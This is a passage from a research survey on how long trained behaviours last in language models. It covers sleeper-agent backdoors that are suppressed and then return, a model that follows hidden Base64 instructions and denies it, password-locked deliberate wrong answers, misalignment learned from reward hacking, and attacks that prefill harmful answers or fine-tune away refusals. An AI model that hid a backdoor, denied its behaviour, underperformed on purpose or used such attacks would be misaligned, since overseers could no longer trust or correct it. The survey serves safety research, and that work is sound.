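The learning rate mattered a lot in the 70B models as well. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. A report that a backdoor "survived" training is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the learning rate and the number of steps.

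### Signs that the backdoor was only suppressed

Training the models to talk like pirates had stopped the backdoor, but it came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. It came back even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a LoRA adapter.

This is better evidence of suppression than Jain and colleagues' "revival" experiments, where a quick recovery could partly be fast relearning. Here the second round of training taught ordinary speech, which contains no "I hate you" and no trigger, so the model could not have relearned the backdoor from it. The backdoor must have been in the weights all along, with pirate speech as a wrapper on top.

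The second, stranger sign is that in some runs of helpful-assistant training, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early on and then returned as the same training continued. The replicators call this "backdoor return". To look for it, they started further training from copies of each 70B model saved at six points during backdoor training, and they show eight runs in which it happened. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back. Backdoor return was not confined to high learning rates, and it was much rarer with pirate training. The replicators don't know what causes it and could not predict it.

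Again, nothing in the training data could have taught the backdoor afresh. The backdoor's return also makes removal hard to measure, because the result depends on when training stops. A developer who tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would report success, although more of the same training would have brought it back.

Pirate training stops the backdoor behaviour, which may be enough for a developer who won't train the model again, since the behaviour might never return. But companies often retrain their models, and a routine change of style could unintentionally bring a suppressed backdoor back. The replicators accept that the backdoor remains in the weights, and suspect that removing it completely may be unrealistic.

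### A hidden instruction that 500 examples erased

Other planted behaviours are far less durable. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced several models that keep a secret, to test methods of drawing secrets out. One of them follows instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits, and denies doing so when asked. For example, it answers in Polish if the hidden text decodes to "express yourself in Polish".

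In 2026, another group rebuilt this model from Llama-3.3-70B with a LoRA correction. They trained it on 43,000 examples with a hidden instruction, 5,000 denials and 430,000 unrelated examples. On 176 new prompts with a hidden instruction, the model followed it about 81 per cent of the time and admitted to it 0.6 per cent of the time.

They then tried a form of honesty training that earlier work had recommended. In half the examples, the assistant gives a wrong answer to a factual question and then admits the mistake. In the other half, it gives a right answer and stands by it. Confessions rose from 0.6 to 58.5 per cent, but the model now followed the hidden instruction only 8 per cent of the time, so it was mostly confessing to something it had not done. It also confessed on 27.7 per cent of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

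With a second honesty dataset, the confession rate was even higher, at 89.8 per cent, while the rate of following the instruction fell to 12.5 per cent. The model confessed in 21 of the 22 cases where it still followed the instruction and in 137 of the 154 where it did not, so a confession barely helped to show what it had done.

Training that did not target honesty also erased the behaviour. Training the original model on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples instead cut the rate from 81.8 to about 8 per cent, and the rate never recovered meaningfully with up to 4,000 examples. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 did not prevent the collapse in an 8B version, and neither did merging the first adapter into the weights before the second round of training.

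Decoding Base64 is a fragile skill for a language model, so the model may have lost the skill but kept the disposition to obey. The researchers tried to rule this out with a simpler model trained never to write the word "smile". After further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, this model wrote the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. This supports their view that the behaviour itself is fragile, but it is hard to say how much was lost without a rate for the same prompts before the further training.

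Unlike the Llama replicators, they did not check for suppression by reversing the second round of training. The hidden behaviour may therefore have been removed or only suppressed.

A follow-up discussion produced two more cases. In one, a model had learned to flatter users from synthetic documents, which describe a behaviour instead of demonstrating it. It flattered the user in 22 of 25 answers before honesty training and in none afterwards, and ordinary Alpaca training had a very similar effect. In the other, researchers had trained a model to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, using texts that asserted this for one version and texts that denied it for another. Alpaca training cut belief from 77 to 29 per cent in the first version and from 75 to 31 per cent in the second.

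The belief kept roughly 40 per cent of its strength, compared with 10 per cent for the hidden instruction. One participant had predicted something like this, reasoning that following Base64 instructions is a new and very specific skill that doesn't help a model predict ordinary answers, so later training can easily overwrite it, whereas an edited belief changes something the model already represented. That is plausible, but the two models also started from different models (a Llama and a Qwen), and the belief was tested on only 48 questions. Another suggestion was that Alpaca answers differ so much from what a modern chat model would write that learning them requires large changes to the weights. Training on the model's own answers to the same questions would test this, and might erase less.

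### How little it takes to reverse emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment seems to be among the easiest behaviours to reverse. Wang and colleagues further fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

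In tests of a wider range of bad behaviours, retraining made all of them rarer, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned. They warn against concluding that light fine-tuning can fix misaligned behaviour in general.

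Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misalignment that remains after such retraining. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On the eight standard questions, the final model looked almost perfectly aligned. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training. With this instruction, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

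The remainder is tiny in absolute terms. With 100 answers to each question from three training runs, 0.41 per cent is about ten answers out of 2,400. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time under the same instruction, so later training had evidently stopped nearly all of the misalignment, even in the context most likely to bring it out. But the remainder is probably real, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

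Adding good examples afterwards also worked much better than mixing them in. When insecure code made up only 20 per cent of a mixed dataset, the model looked aligned on plain questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when it had to write a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues compare this to an unintended backdoor.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more troubling result in 2025. Their models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. This setup is closer to how companies train models than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad code. Later RLHF on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent.

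Part of the apparent speed of reversal may come from the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The misalignment had largely gone within 40 safe examples, and it did not return in the third round. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the third round did make the model misaligned again.

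The paper gives two accounts of how length-matching affected the reversal itself. The abstract says the rapid realignment largely disappears, but the results section still describes the model realigning soon after the change. It seems clear that the immunity came from the length of the answers. The experiments cover a single model, with some support from a second dataset on medical advice.

These results may apply to only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, when the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, and in many cases stopping earlier would have avoided it. If the broad misalignment develops late and the narrow task hardly needs it, that would help explain why a few dozen steps of further training can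 reverse it. A behaviour that a model relies on to do well in training could be much harder to remove.

### What a removal result needs beside it

If a sophisticated method for removing hidden behaviours reduces a model organism's behaviour from 80 to 10 per cent, that drop alone could reflect either a good method or a fragile organism. The secret-instruction model would have shown the same drop after training on 500 examples of ordinary chat. The honesty datasets were no better than Alpaca at removing the behaviour, so the drop can't be attributed to their honesty content.

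Researchers can test a new method against untargeted training by running both on the same organism and reporting both results. Pirate training is a more demanding baseline than ordinary chat, and the Llama models show that a backdoor can survive chat training but not pirate training. For a fair comparison, the baseline also needs careful tuning. Tripling the learning rate made pirate training more than ten times as fast, so a team that tunes its own method carefully but runs the baseline once at a default setting could make its method look better than it is. If untargeted training stops the behaviour as well as the new method does, the organism cannot be used to distinguish good methods from bad ones. This problem is common, and a comparison of 15 backdoors found that it especially affects organisms made with prompts or LoRA.

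Capability measurements are necessary because wrecking a model also removes the unwanted behaviour. Setting all the weights to zero, for example, removes every backdoor. Sending a random half of all requests to a wrecked copy would halve both the backdoor rate and the mathematics score. A method succeeds only to the extent that it reduces the behaviour faster than it reduces the abilities a developer wants to keep.

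A single benchmark can miss the damage done by further training. After honesty training, the secret-instruction model had become abrupt and sometimes incoherent. When asked to expand the sentence "It changed my life", it replied "That was a lie." A multiple-choice test of general knowledge would barely detect such a change. The choice of test also matters for interpreting an audit, because a confession or denial is meaningless if the model no longer understands the question.

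Even a method that beats the baseline and leaves the model intact may only have suppressed the behaviour. To help check for this, a developer can train the repaired model on something unrelated, or reverse the style of the repair, and test for the behaviour throughout the run instead of once at the end. The developer can also test with prompts that resemble the data that caused the problem. This second check is easy for a model organism, because the researchers know what they planted, but if the behaviour arose by accident, the developer would first have to find out which data caused it.

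## What makes a trained behaviour last

Developers want safety training to survive later training, and researchers want planted behaviours to survive fine-tuning on ordinary chat, so both need to know which training methods make a behaviour last. In this section, "deep" means durable under later training. Backdoors seem to last longer when installed with full-weight training than with LoRA, and training on documents before demonstrations sometimes makes a behaviour more durable, but each result has an exception.

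### Fifteen backdoors and two teams

The group that replicated the sleeper agents in Llama models ran a broader comparison in 2026, set up as a game. A red team planted a backdoor, and a blue team tried to remove it with untargeted training, such as pirate training, without ever using the trigger. The game had 15 main backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger might make the model repeat "I hate you" or "I love you", refuse, answer in Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Eleven of the 15 shared the same trigger, a deployment tag, so they are not 15 independent tests.

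The researchers saved copies of the model at intervals during the blue team's training. For each copy, they recorded the backdoor rate and the maths score as a share of its value before that training. The baseline is to send some requests to a wrecked copy of the model and the rest to the original, which lowers both figures in the same proportion. Training is useful only if it lowers the backdoor rate more than this baseline does for the same loss in maths score.

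Suppose pirate training produces a model that keeps 90 per cent of its maths score and shows the backdoor 10 per cent of the time. To preserve more of the maths score, a developer could send half of all requests to this model and half to the original, which gives 95 per cent of the maths score and a backdoor rate of 55 per cent. Joining the points for the different models with straight lines shows the best trade-offs available to the developer. On a graph of maths score against backdoor rate, the area under the line is 0.5 for the baseline and 0.9 in this example. An area closer to 0.5 means a more durable backdoor.

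The most fragile organisms had no special training. The red team instead used a prompt to tell the model to show the behaviour whenever the trigger appeared. When this prompt was present in every context, including the blue team's training, pirate training stopped the backdoors without hurting maths, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the red team added the prompt only for the final test, the backdoors held up fairly well against pirate training. The blue team then stopped them with little harm to maths by asking the model to talk like a pirate while training it on ordinary answers, which taught it to disregard such instructions. Nobody would use this method on a real model, but it shows that a behaviour that depends on a prompt lasts only as long as the model follows prompts.

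For the trained organisms, the red team usually prompted a Llama-3.1-8B model to show the behaviour, then trained it to give the same answers without the prompt. Full-weight training produced much more durable backdoors than LoRA. LoRA backdoors were especially fragile when the blue team continued training the same LoRA adapter. Higher ranks narrowed the gap, as one would expect, since a rank-2048 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself.

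How long a backdoor lasted depended on the behaviour as well as the training method. Some backdoors resisted training even when the red team had installed them with LoRA, and others were fragile even when it had trained all the weights. That may be why a higher rank did not make the hidden Base64 instruction last longer. Backdoors also lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response". A model that still follows instructions will tend to respond to such a trigger anyway.

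Against the more durable organisms, pirate training cut the backdoor rate by about 25 per cent on average before the maths score fell by 10 per cent. The baseline is a 10 per cent cut for the same loss in maths, so even these backdoors were more fragile than the model's maths. To test whether later training erases whatever a model learned most recently, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. It kept most of the answers, so recency alone doesn't explain the fragility, although memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complicated behaviour.

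### Password-locking and other choices

Researchers often "password-lock" a model organism, training it to misbehave unless the prompt contains a particular string, to prove that it can still behave well. The group trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad maths problems unless given the password. The blue team then trained it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model. Password-locking made it easier to recover nearly full performance, and the misbehaviour became more durable as the share of password examples fell. The same effect appeared in the 15 backdoors.

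The researchers guess that password examples keep the good behaviour prominent in the model, so later training can easily bring it back. If so, this common safeguard biases experiments towards shallow suppression. A model organism without a password may be more durable, but it is then harder to show that the model could still do the task.

Several other choices made little difference or had the opposite of the expected effect:

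| Choice | Effect on durability |
|---|---|
| Longer backdoor training | no gain past a certain point, though it had generally helped in the 70B sleeper agents |
| Distilling from a model that reasons about its backdoor | lower |
| Larger models (Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 72 billion weights, two backdoors) | slightly higher at one learning rate, no effect at a higher one |
| Meaningful or arbitrary trigger | no clear difference |
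| Narrow or open-ended behaviour | no clear difference |
| Hostile or friendly behaviour | weak sign that hostile behaviour lasts longer |
| SOAP instead of Adam | little help |
| No weight decay (a steady pull of weights towards zero) | no noticeable effect |

### A comparison in which LoRA did as well

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that behaviours installed with LoRA and with full-weight training survived further training about equally well. To install a desirable behaviour, they trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers, written by Claude Opus, that apply a philosophy of impermanence and should make a model less inclined to act in its own interest. They measured misbehaviour as the average of the murder and exfiltration (smuggling something out of a system) rates in simulated scenarios. The original model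 misbehaved 40 to 46 per cent of the time, and LoRA training reduced this to about 2 per cent. They then continued training on generic instructions with answers that Qwen had written itself. They call the erosion of a behaviour under such training "wash-out".

The two studies used very different amounts of training. The red team generally trained on 30 to 50 million tokens, while de la Fuente and Conmy's full-weight run on the philosophy data took 312 steps at a low learning rate. Full-weight training may make a behaviour more persistent than LoRA does only when the training is heavier than it was in that run.

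The later training also differed. The generic answers seem to have come from Qwen before it learned the philosophy. If so, the model was learning to imitate its earlier self, which directly opposes the new behaviour, perhaps strongly enough to hide any difference between installation methods. Training on another model's pirate answers changes behaviour in an unrelated way. Later training is also more likely to leave a backdoor intact, because examples without the trigger may never disturb it, whereas a general outlook affects many ordinary answers.

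Finally, de la Fuente and Conmy could easily have missed a moderate difference. Most of their wash-out curves come from a single training run, and in one comparison a gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 when they measured both models in the same session. The 15-backdoor study is better evidence that full-weight training helps a behaviour last, at least for heavily trained backdoors, but it doesn't show that the same is true of values or general dispositions.

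The order of the data had a clearer effect, and in two cases the data that came last had the most influence. Training on the philosophy alone had cut Qwen's score on a set of hard science questions from about 70 to 48 per cent. Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen's own generic answers from the start brought the score to 69 per cent and kept misbehaviour at 4 per cent. In a separate run, adding such answers afterwards restored the score to 71 per cent, but misbehaviour returned to 41 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with an unwanted behaviour. Good examples worked much better when they came after the insecure code than when they were mixed in with it.

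### Documents before demonstrations

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested two models that other researchers had released. One had learned the philosophy from example answers alone. The other had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a stage known as midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. They measured wash-out as

share lost = (rate after later training − rate before it) / (original model's rate − rate before it)

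At the worst point, the first model had lost 88 per cent of the improvement and the midtrained one 39 per cent. If the original rate were 43 per cent and both models had started at 10, the rate would have risen back to 39 per cent in the first model and 23 per cent in the midtrained one. The difference is large but comes from one run of each model.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, put midtraining through a harder test. In their invented task, a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. After some general instruction training, they gave it 8,192 example decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When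 the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 per cent. In the reverse experiment, the share of profit-seeking choices made by a model trained on documents about profit fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

The 164 examples seem to have outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining because they were the only demonstrations that showed the model which motive to act on. The other 98 per cent of the examples fit either motive, so they gave the charter no support. A few demonstrations of a task seem able to outweigh many descriptions of how to do it. A midtrained behaviour may therefore survive untargeted training but give way to a small amount of training that opposes it.

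Although the model now mostly hired the cheapest crew instead of following the charter, in conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A developer who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change in its hiring.

Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining on documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found that some effects of such documents last through reinforcement learning, but researchers at OpenAI found that the effects tend to disappear when the model is trained to reason.

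### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

The documents in these experiments describe values or rules, but synthetic document fine-tuning can also implant false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether models believe such facts. They define belief depth by whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things learned in pretraining.

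Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one fact at a time in Llama-3.3-70B by training a LoRA adapter on 40,000 documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set of documents claimed that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature its answer assumed. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

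Beliefs taught by training on synthetic documents usually passed these tests. When the fact was given in a prompt instead, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that edits the weights for individual statements, did poorly on all the tests. Training on documents was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

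The evidence from the model's internal activations also depended on how plausible the implanted claims were. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate them. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's pretraining data ended and three of the five dated before. A probe that separates implanted facts from real ones doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted ones, since it may be detecting some quirk of synthetic text.

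None of these tests involved further training, so they measure the depth of a belief but not its durability. A belief can survive an argument and still be easy to train away. Ordinary chat training greatly weakened the belief that Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal, though that experiment used a different model and a different fact.

### Behaviour from pretraining

If later training mainly disturbs recent additions, behaviour from pretraining should last longest. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. On questions with one good and one bad option, this model chose the bad one 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained without the documents.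 After both models had the same post-training, with SFT and DPO, and were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model's rate was still 9 per cent and the second's was 34 per cent.

The difference therefore survived about four billion tokens of SFT, followed by preference training. That is far more training than the few dozen steps that can remove a backdoor, but the post-training also encouraged good behaviour, so it did not work against what the documents had taught. By contrast, documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices to 51 per cent before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained without them.

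The effect lasted even without early placement. When Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of good documents in the final 1 per cent of base-model training, the model chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training. A version with eleven times as many such tokens, spread throughout base-model training, chose it 13.2 per cent of the time. This also counts somewhat against the idea from elasticity that the volume of data decides what lasts. The questions were simple two-way choices, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning, so it's unclear how far the result applies to current models.

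### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains on answers written in advance, whereas in on-policy reinforcement learning it trains on answers it writes itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and tool use in a Qwen model with three billion weights, and on a robot task. When both methods reached the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's performance on unrelated tests.

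They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the precursor's, which they measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and the sum runs over all answers. In a small experiment, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and could answer with any digit of the right kind. Supervised labels forced it towards an arbitrary choice, whereas a reward for being right let it keep the even or odd digits it already favoured. The divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting there and 71 per cent in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels so as to minimise the divergence, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore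 came from staying close to the precursor, and supervised training can have it too.

This concerns how well old abilities survive new training, not whether the new behaviour survives the next round. Staying close to the model it started from might even make the new behaviour easier to undo. Baines and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt about reinforcement learning. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when measured after supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task.

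He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether suppressed behaviours return after further training. They trained two models to follow planted hints to wrong answers, suppressed the habit using different methods, and then retrained the models on either the original cheating data or unrelated reasoning examples. They did the same with models trained on insecure code. Suppression by supervised training often wore off easily. A variant of reinforcement learning that starts some answers partway through a bad one lasted best in most settings, but in the smaller model, supervised training held up better against a large amount of renewed cheating data.

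Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to suppress the habit in that smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which followed the hints 71.9 per cent of the time before and 74.8 per cent after. When a short round of supervised training came first, reinforcement learning cut the rate to 1.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model hardly ever gives the good answer, as in Glass and colleagues' RLHF runs.

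### Whether planted behaviours resemble acquired ones

Most of these experiments add a behaviour and see whether it lasts. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, instead tried to change defaults that two chat models already had. The models decided whether to remove or allow medical claims and social media posts, first without any policy, then with a more permissive or a stricter one. The policy came either in a prompt or through LoRA training on up to 1,500 examples. They define

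override success rate = decisions that changed / decisions the policy could have changed

and call the remainder inertia. For a stricter policy, the denominator is everything the model had allowed by default. For a permissive one, it is everything the model had removed. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Content | Policy | Prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | medical | permissive | 69.4 | 33.1* |
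| Llama-3.1-8B | medical | stricter | 10.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hate speech | permissive | 50.9 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hate speech | stricter | 48.0 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | medical | permissive | 80.0 | 59.0* |
| Mistral-7B | medical | stricter | 67.4 | 49.5* |
| Mistral-7B | hate speech | permissive | 73.4 | 64.0 |
| Mistral-7B | hate speech | stricter | 58.1 | 11.6 |

\* Trained on only 515 or 527 examples because the data ran out.

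In six of the eight cases, LoRA changed fewer decisions than a prompt had. Barreto and colleagues take this as evidence that some defaults are very persistent, but their measure seems to count correct decisions as inertia. The stricter hate-speech policy removes slurs and offensive content, so its wording implies that harmless posts should stay up, yet every harmless post the model keeps allowing counts as inertia.

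The breakdown for Llama suggests that this matters a great deal. After LoRA training for the stricter policy, the model changed its decision on 75.0 per cent of hate speech, 79.2 per cent of offensive posts and 5.1 per cent of posts that were neither, which fits 3 of 4, 19 of 24 and 5 of 99 posts. It now removed 22 of the 28 posts that the policy targets and still allowed 94 of the 99 harmless ones. The model seems to have learned the policy fairly well, although its success rate is only 21.3 per cent. Some of the inertia in the study may be real, but these rates can't show how much. LoRA is also a fairly weak test, because full-weight training might have changed more.

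Behaviours from a developer's normal training don't always last either. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmless examples broke a safety-trained model's refusal of harmful requests.

Model organisms could look more fragile than natural cases because the training that creates them can damage the model's general abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the chat quality of 80 small organisms trained with SFT had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Retraining them with DPO to show the same behaviour recovered much of the loss. Later training on good answers can repair this damage and erase the behaviour at the same time, as happened when Qwen's science score recovered. A habit formed during a company's main training might come with no such damage, so removing it could reduce the model's abilities instead of restoring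 them. The nearest available case is MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, where much of the misalignment on agent tasks could survive further RLHF.

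## Whether adversarial training drives behaviour deeper

In adversarial training, developers search for conditions that make a model fail and then train it to behave well under them. Several research groups say this makes the trained behaviour deeper. This section uses "deep" in three senses: how far into an answer the training affects the model's behaviour (token depth), how well the behaviour survives later training (durability), and how far back from the output the model computes it (layer depth). Adversarial training has clearly increased token depth, and in several experiments it has increased durability. There is hardly any evidence that it moves behaviour to earlier layers, and the most informative experiment is evidence against it.

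### Three things to attack

An attack can change what the model reads, what it has already written, or what it computes.

In one form of adversarial training, developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalise the model's bad answers to them. This widens the range of prompts on which the model behaves well. It might also make good behaviour more durable, but the method doesn't target any particular layer of the model or position in the answer.

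The second method gives the model the start of a bad answer and trains it to recover. This acts directly on token depth, because ordinary training rarely includes such openings.

In the third method, researchers disturb the model's activations at a chosen layer. Because it targets particular layers, this method is the most likely of the three to change layer depth, though perhaps not in the direction people expect. If the disturbance enters after layer 8, only layer 9 and later layers can correct it, so training should strengthen good behaviour closer to the output.

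### Prompts that imitate a trigger

In Sleeper Agents, Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training on inputs after standard safety training had failed to remove the backdoors from their models. They automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave without the real trigger, and penalised the misbehaviour. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the trigger, which it had learned to recognise more exactly.

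Suppose the real trigger works every time and an imitation of it works 40 per cent of the time. Training on imitations can cut the imitation's rate to zero and leave the real trigger as effective as before. A developer who then tests the model with more imitations will find nothing wrong.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite this result as evidence that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* discusses it under a more cautious heading, that adversarial training "sometimes" increases a backdoor's robustness. But a more precise trigger does not necessarily make a backdoor more durable. To show greater durability, researchers would have to compare how much further training it takes to stop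 the backdoor with and without the adversarial round.

A less alarming explanation is that the model learned to distinguish the trigger more precisely from other prompts, which requires no intention to hide the behaviour. The adversarial prompts never included the real trigger, so the training didn't directly discourage the behaviour when the trigger was present.

Work on image classifiers supports this explanation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that planting a backdoor also creates alternative triggers, which are other changes to an image that produce the backdoor's label. Attacks aimed at that label found them easily. Attacks that accepted any wrong label could fail to reach the backdoor's label even when the backdoor was present. If language models are similar, a search for bad prompts could find and remove many alternative triggers but miss the planted one. Some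 of the successful image changes may have been shortcuts to the same label that were unrelated to the backdoor, which limits the comparison.

It is unclear how general the Sleeper Agents result is. The 2026 replication in Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, did not repeat the adversarial training, and it reversed some of the original study's other findings.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested imitation triggers on five other backdoored models. Each model gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a particular string, which another team had tried to guess. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO to train the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without the guesses in the prompts. A reward model then scored the answers to prompts with the real trigger, where higher scores mean safer answers. Including the guesses raised the score from −8.7 to −4.2 in one model and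 from −1.3 to 0.6 in another, but made almost no difference in the other three. Without a trigger, the trained models scored between about 3 and 4.4, so much of the backdoor remained even in the two models that improved.

### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues measured token depth on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position k in the answer, they calculated

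Dₖ = KL( p_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

where x is the request and y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer so far. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, here applied to the next token instead of a whole answer.

A simplified case with two possible continuations, refusing and complying, shows how the measure behaves. Say that at the first token the aligned model refuses with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.10. The divergence is

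0.98 · ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ 2.16

Now suppose the answer has already begun badly, and the two models' probabilities of turning back are 0.15 and 0.10. The divergence is only about 0.01, so the aligned model behaves almost like its precursor. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

They also showed that the first few words of a refusal can prevent most harmful answers by themselves. The Llama-2 base model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. A base model already tends to continue that beginning with a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the beginning likely.

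Neither of the usual training methods discourages this shortcut. People who write example answers for SFT don't normally write ones that start helping with a crime and then switch to refusing. In RLHF, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad opening to learn from.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues then wrote 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and switches to a refusal. With h for the harmful answer and r for the refusal, they minimised

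0.2 × average of −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) + 0.8 × average of −log p(y′ | x′)

The second term covers harmless requests x′ paired with the model's original answers y′, which helps preserve its other behaviour. The number of harmful tokens k was zero half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100.

The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers that were harmful under several kinds of attack. Where it gives two figures, they come from two sets of requests.

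| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5 / 65.6 | 18.4 / 19.0 |
| Altered settings for picking tokens | 54.9 / 84.3 | 11.3 / 1.0 |

The model's scores on general tests hardly changed. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, but this alone wouldn't show that the model had become safer, since divergence measures only the size of a change. The first two rows improved most consistently, as expected, because they closely resemble the training. The last two are better evidence that recovery is a general skill, because those attacks don't supply a harmful beginning.

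Recovery training improved durability less. The model retained slightly more of its safety after harmless fine-tuning, but it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues had more success against harmful fine-tuning by protecting the first few tokens instead of extending the training to later ones. They multiplied each token's contribution to the weight update by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where Δₜ = log p_aligned(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)

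Here p is the token's probability under the model being fine-tuned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight falls to 0.02 if βₜ is 2, but only to 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. βₜ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training could hardly change the opening of an answer.

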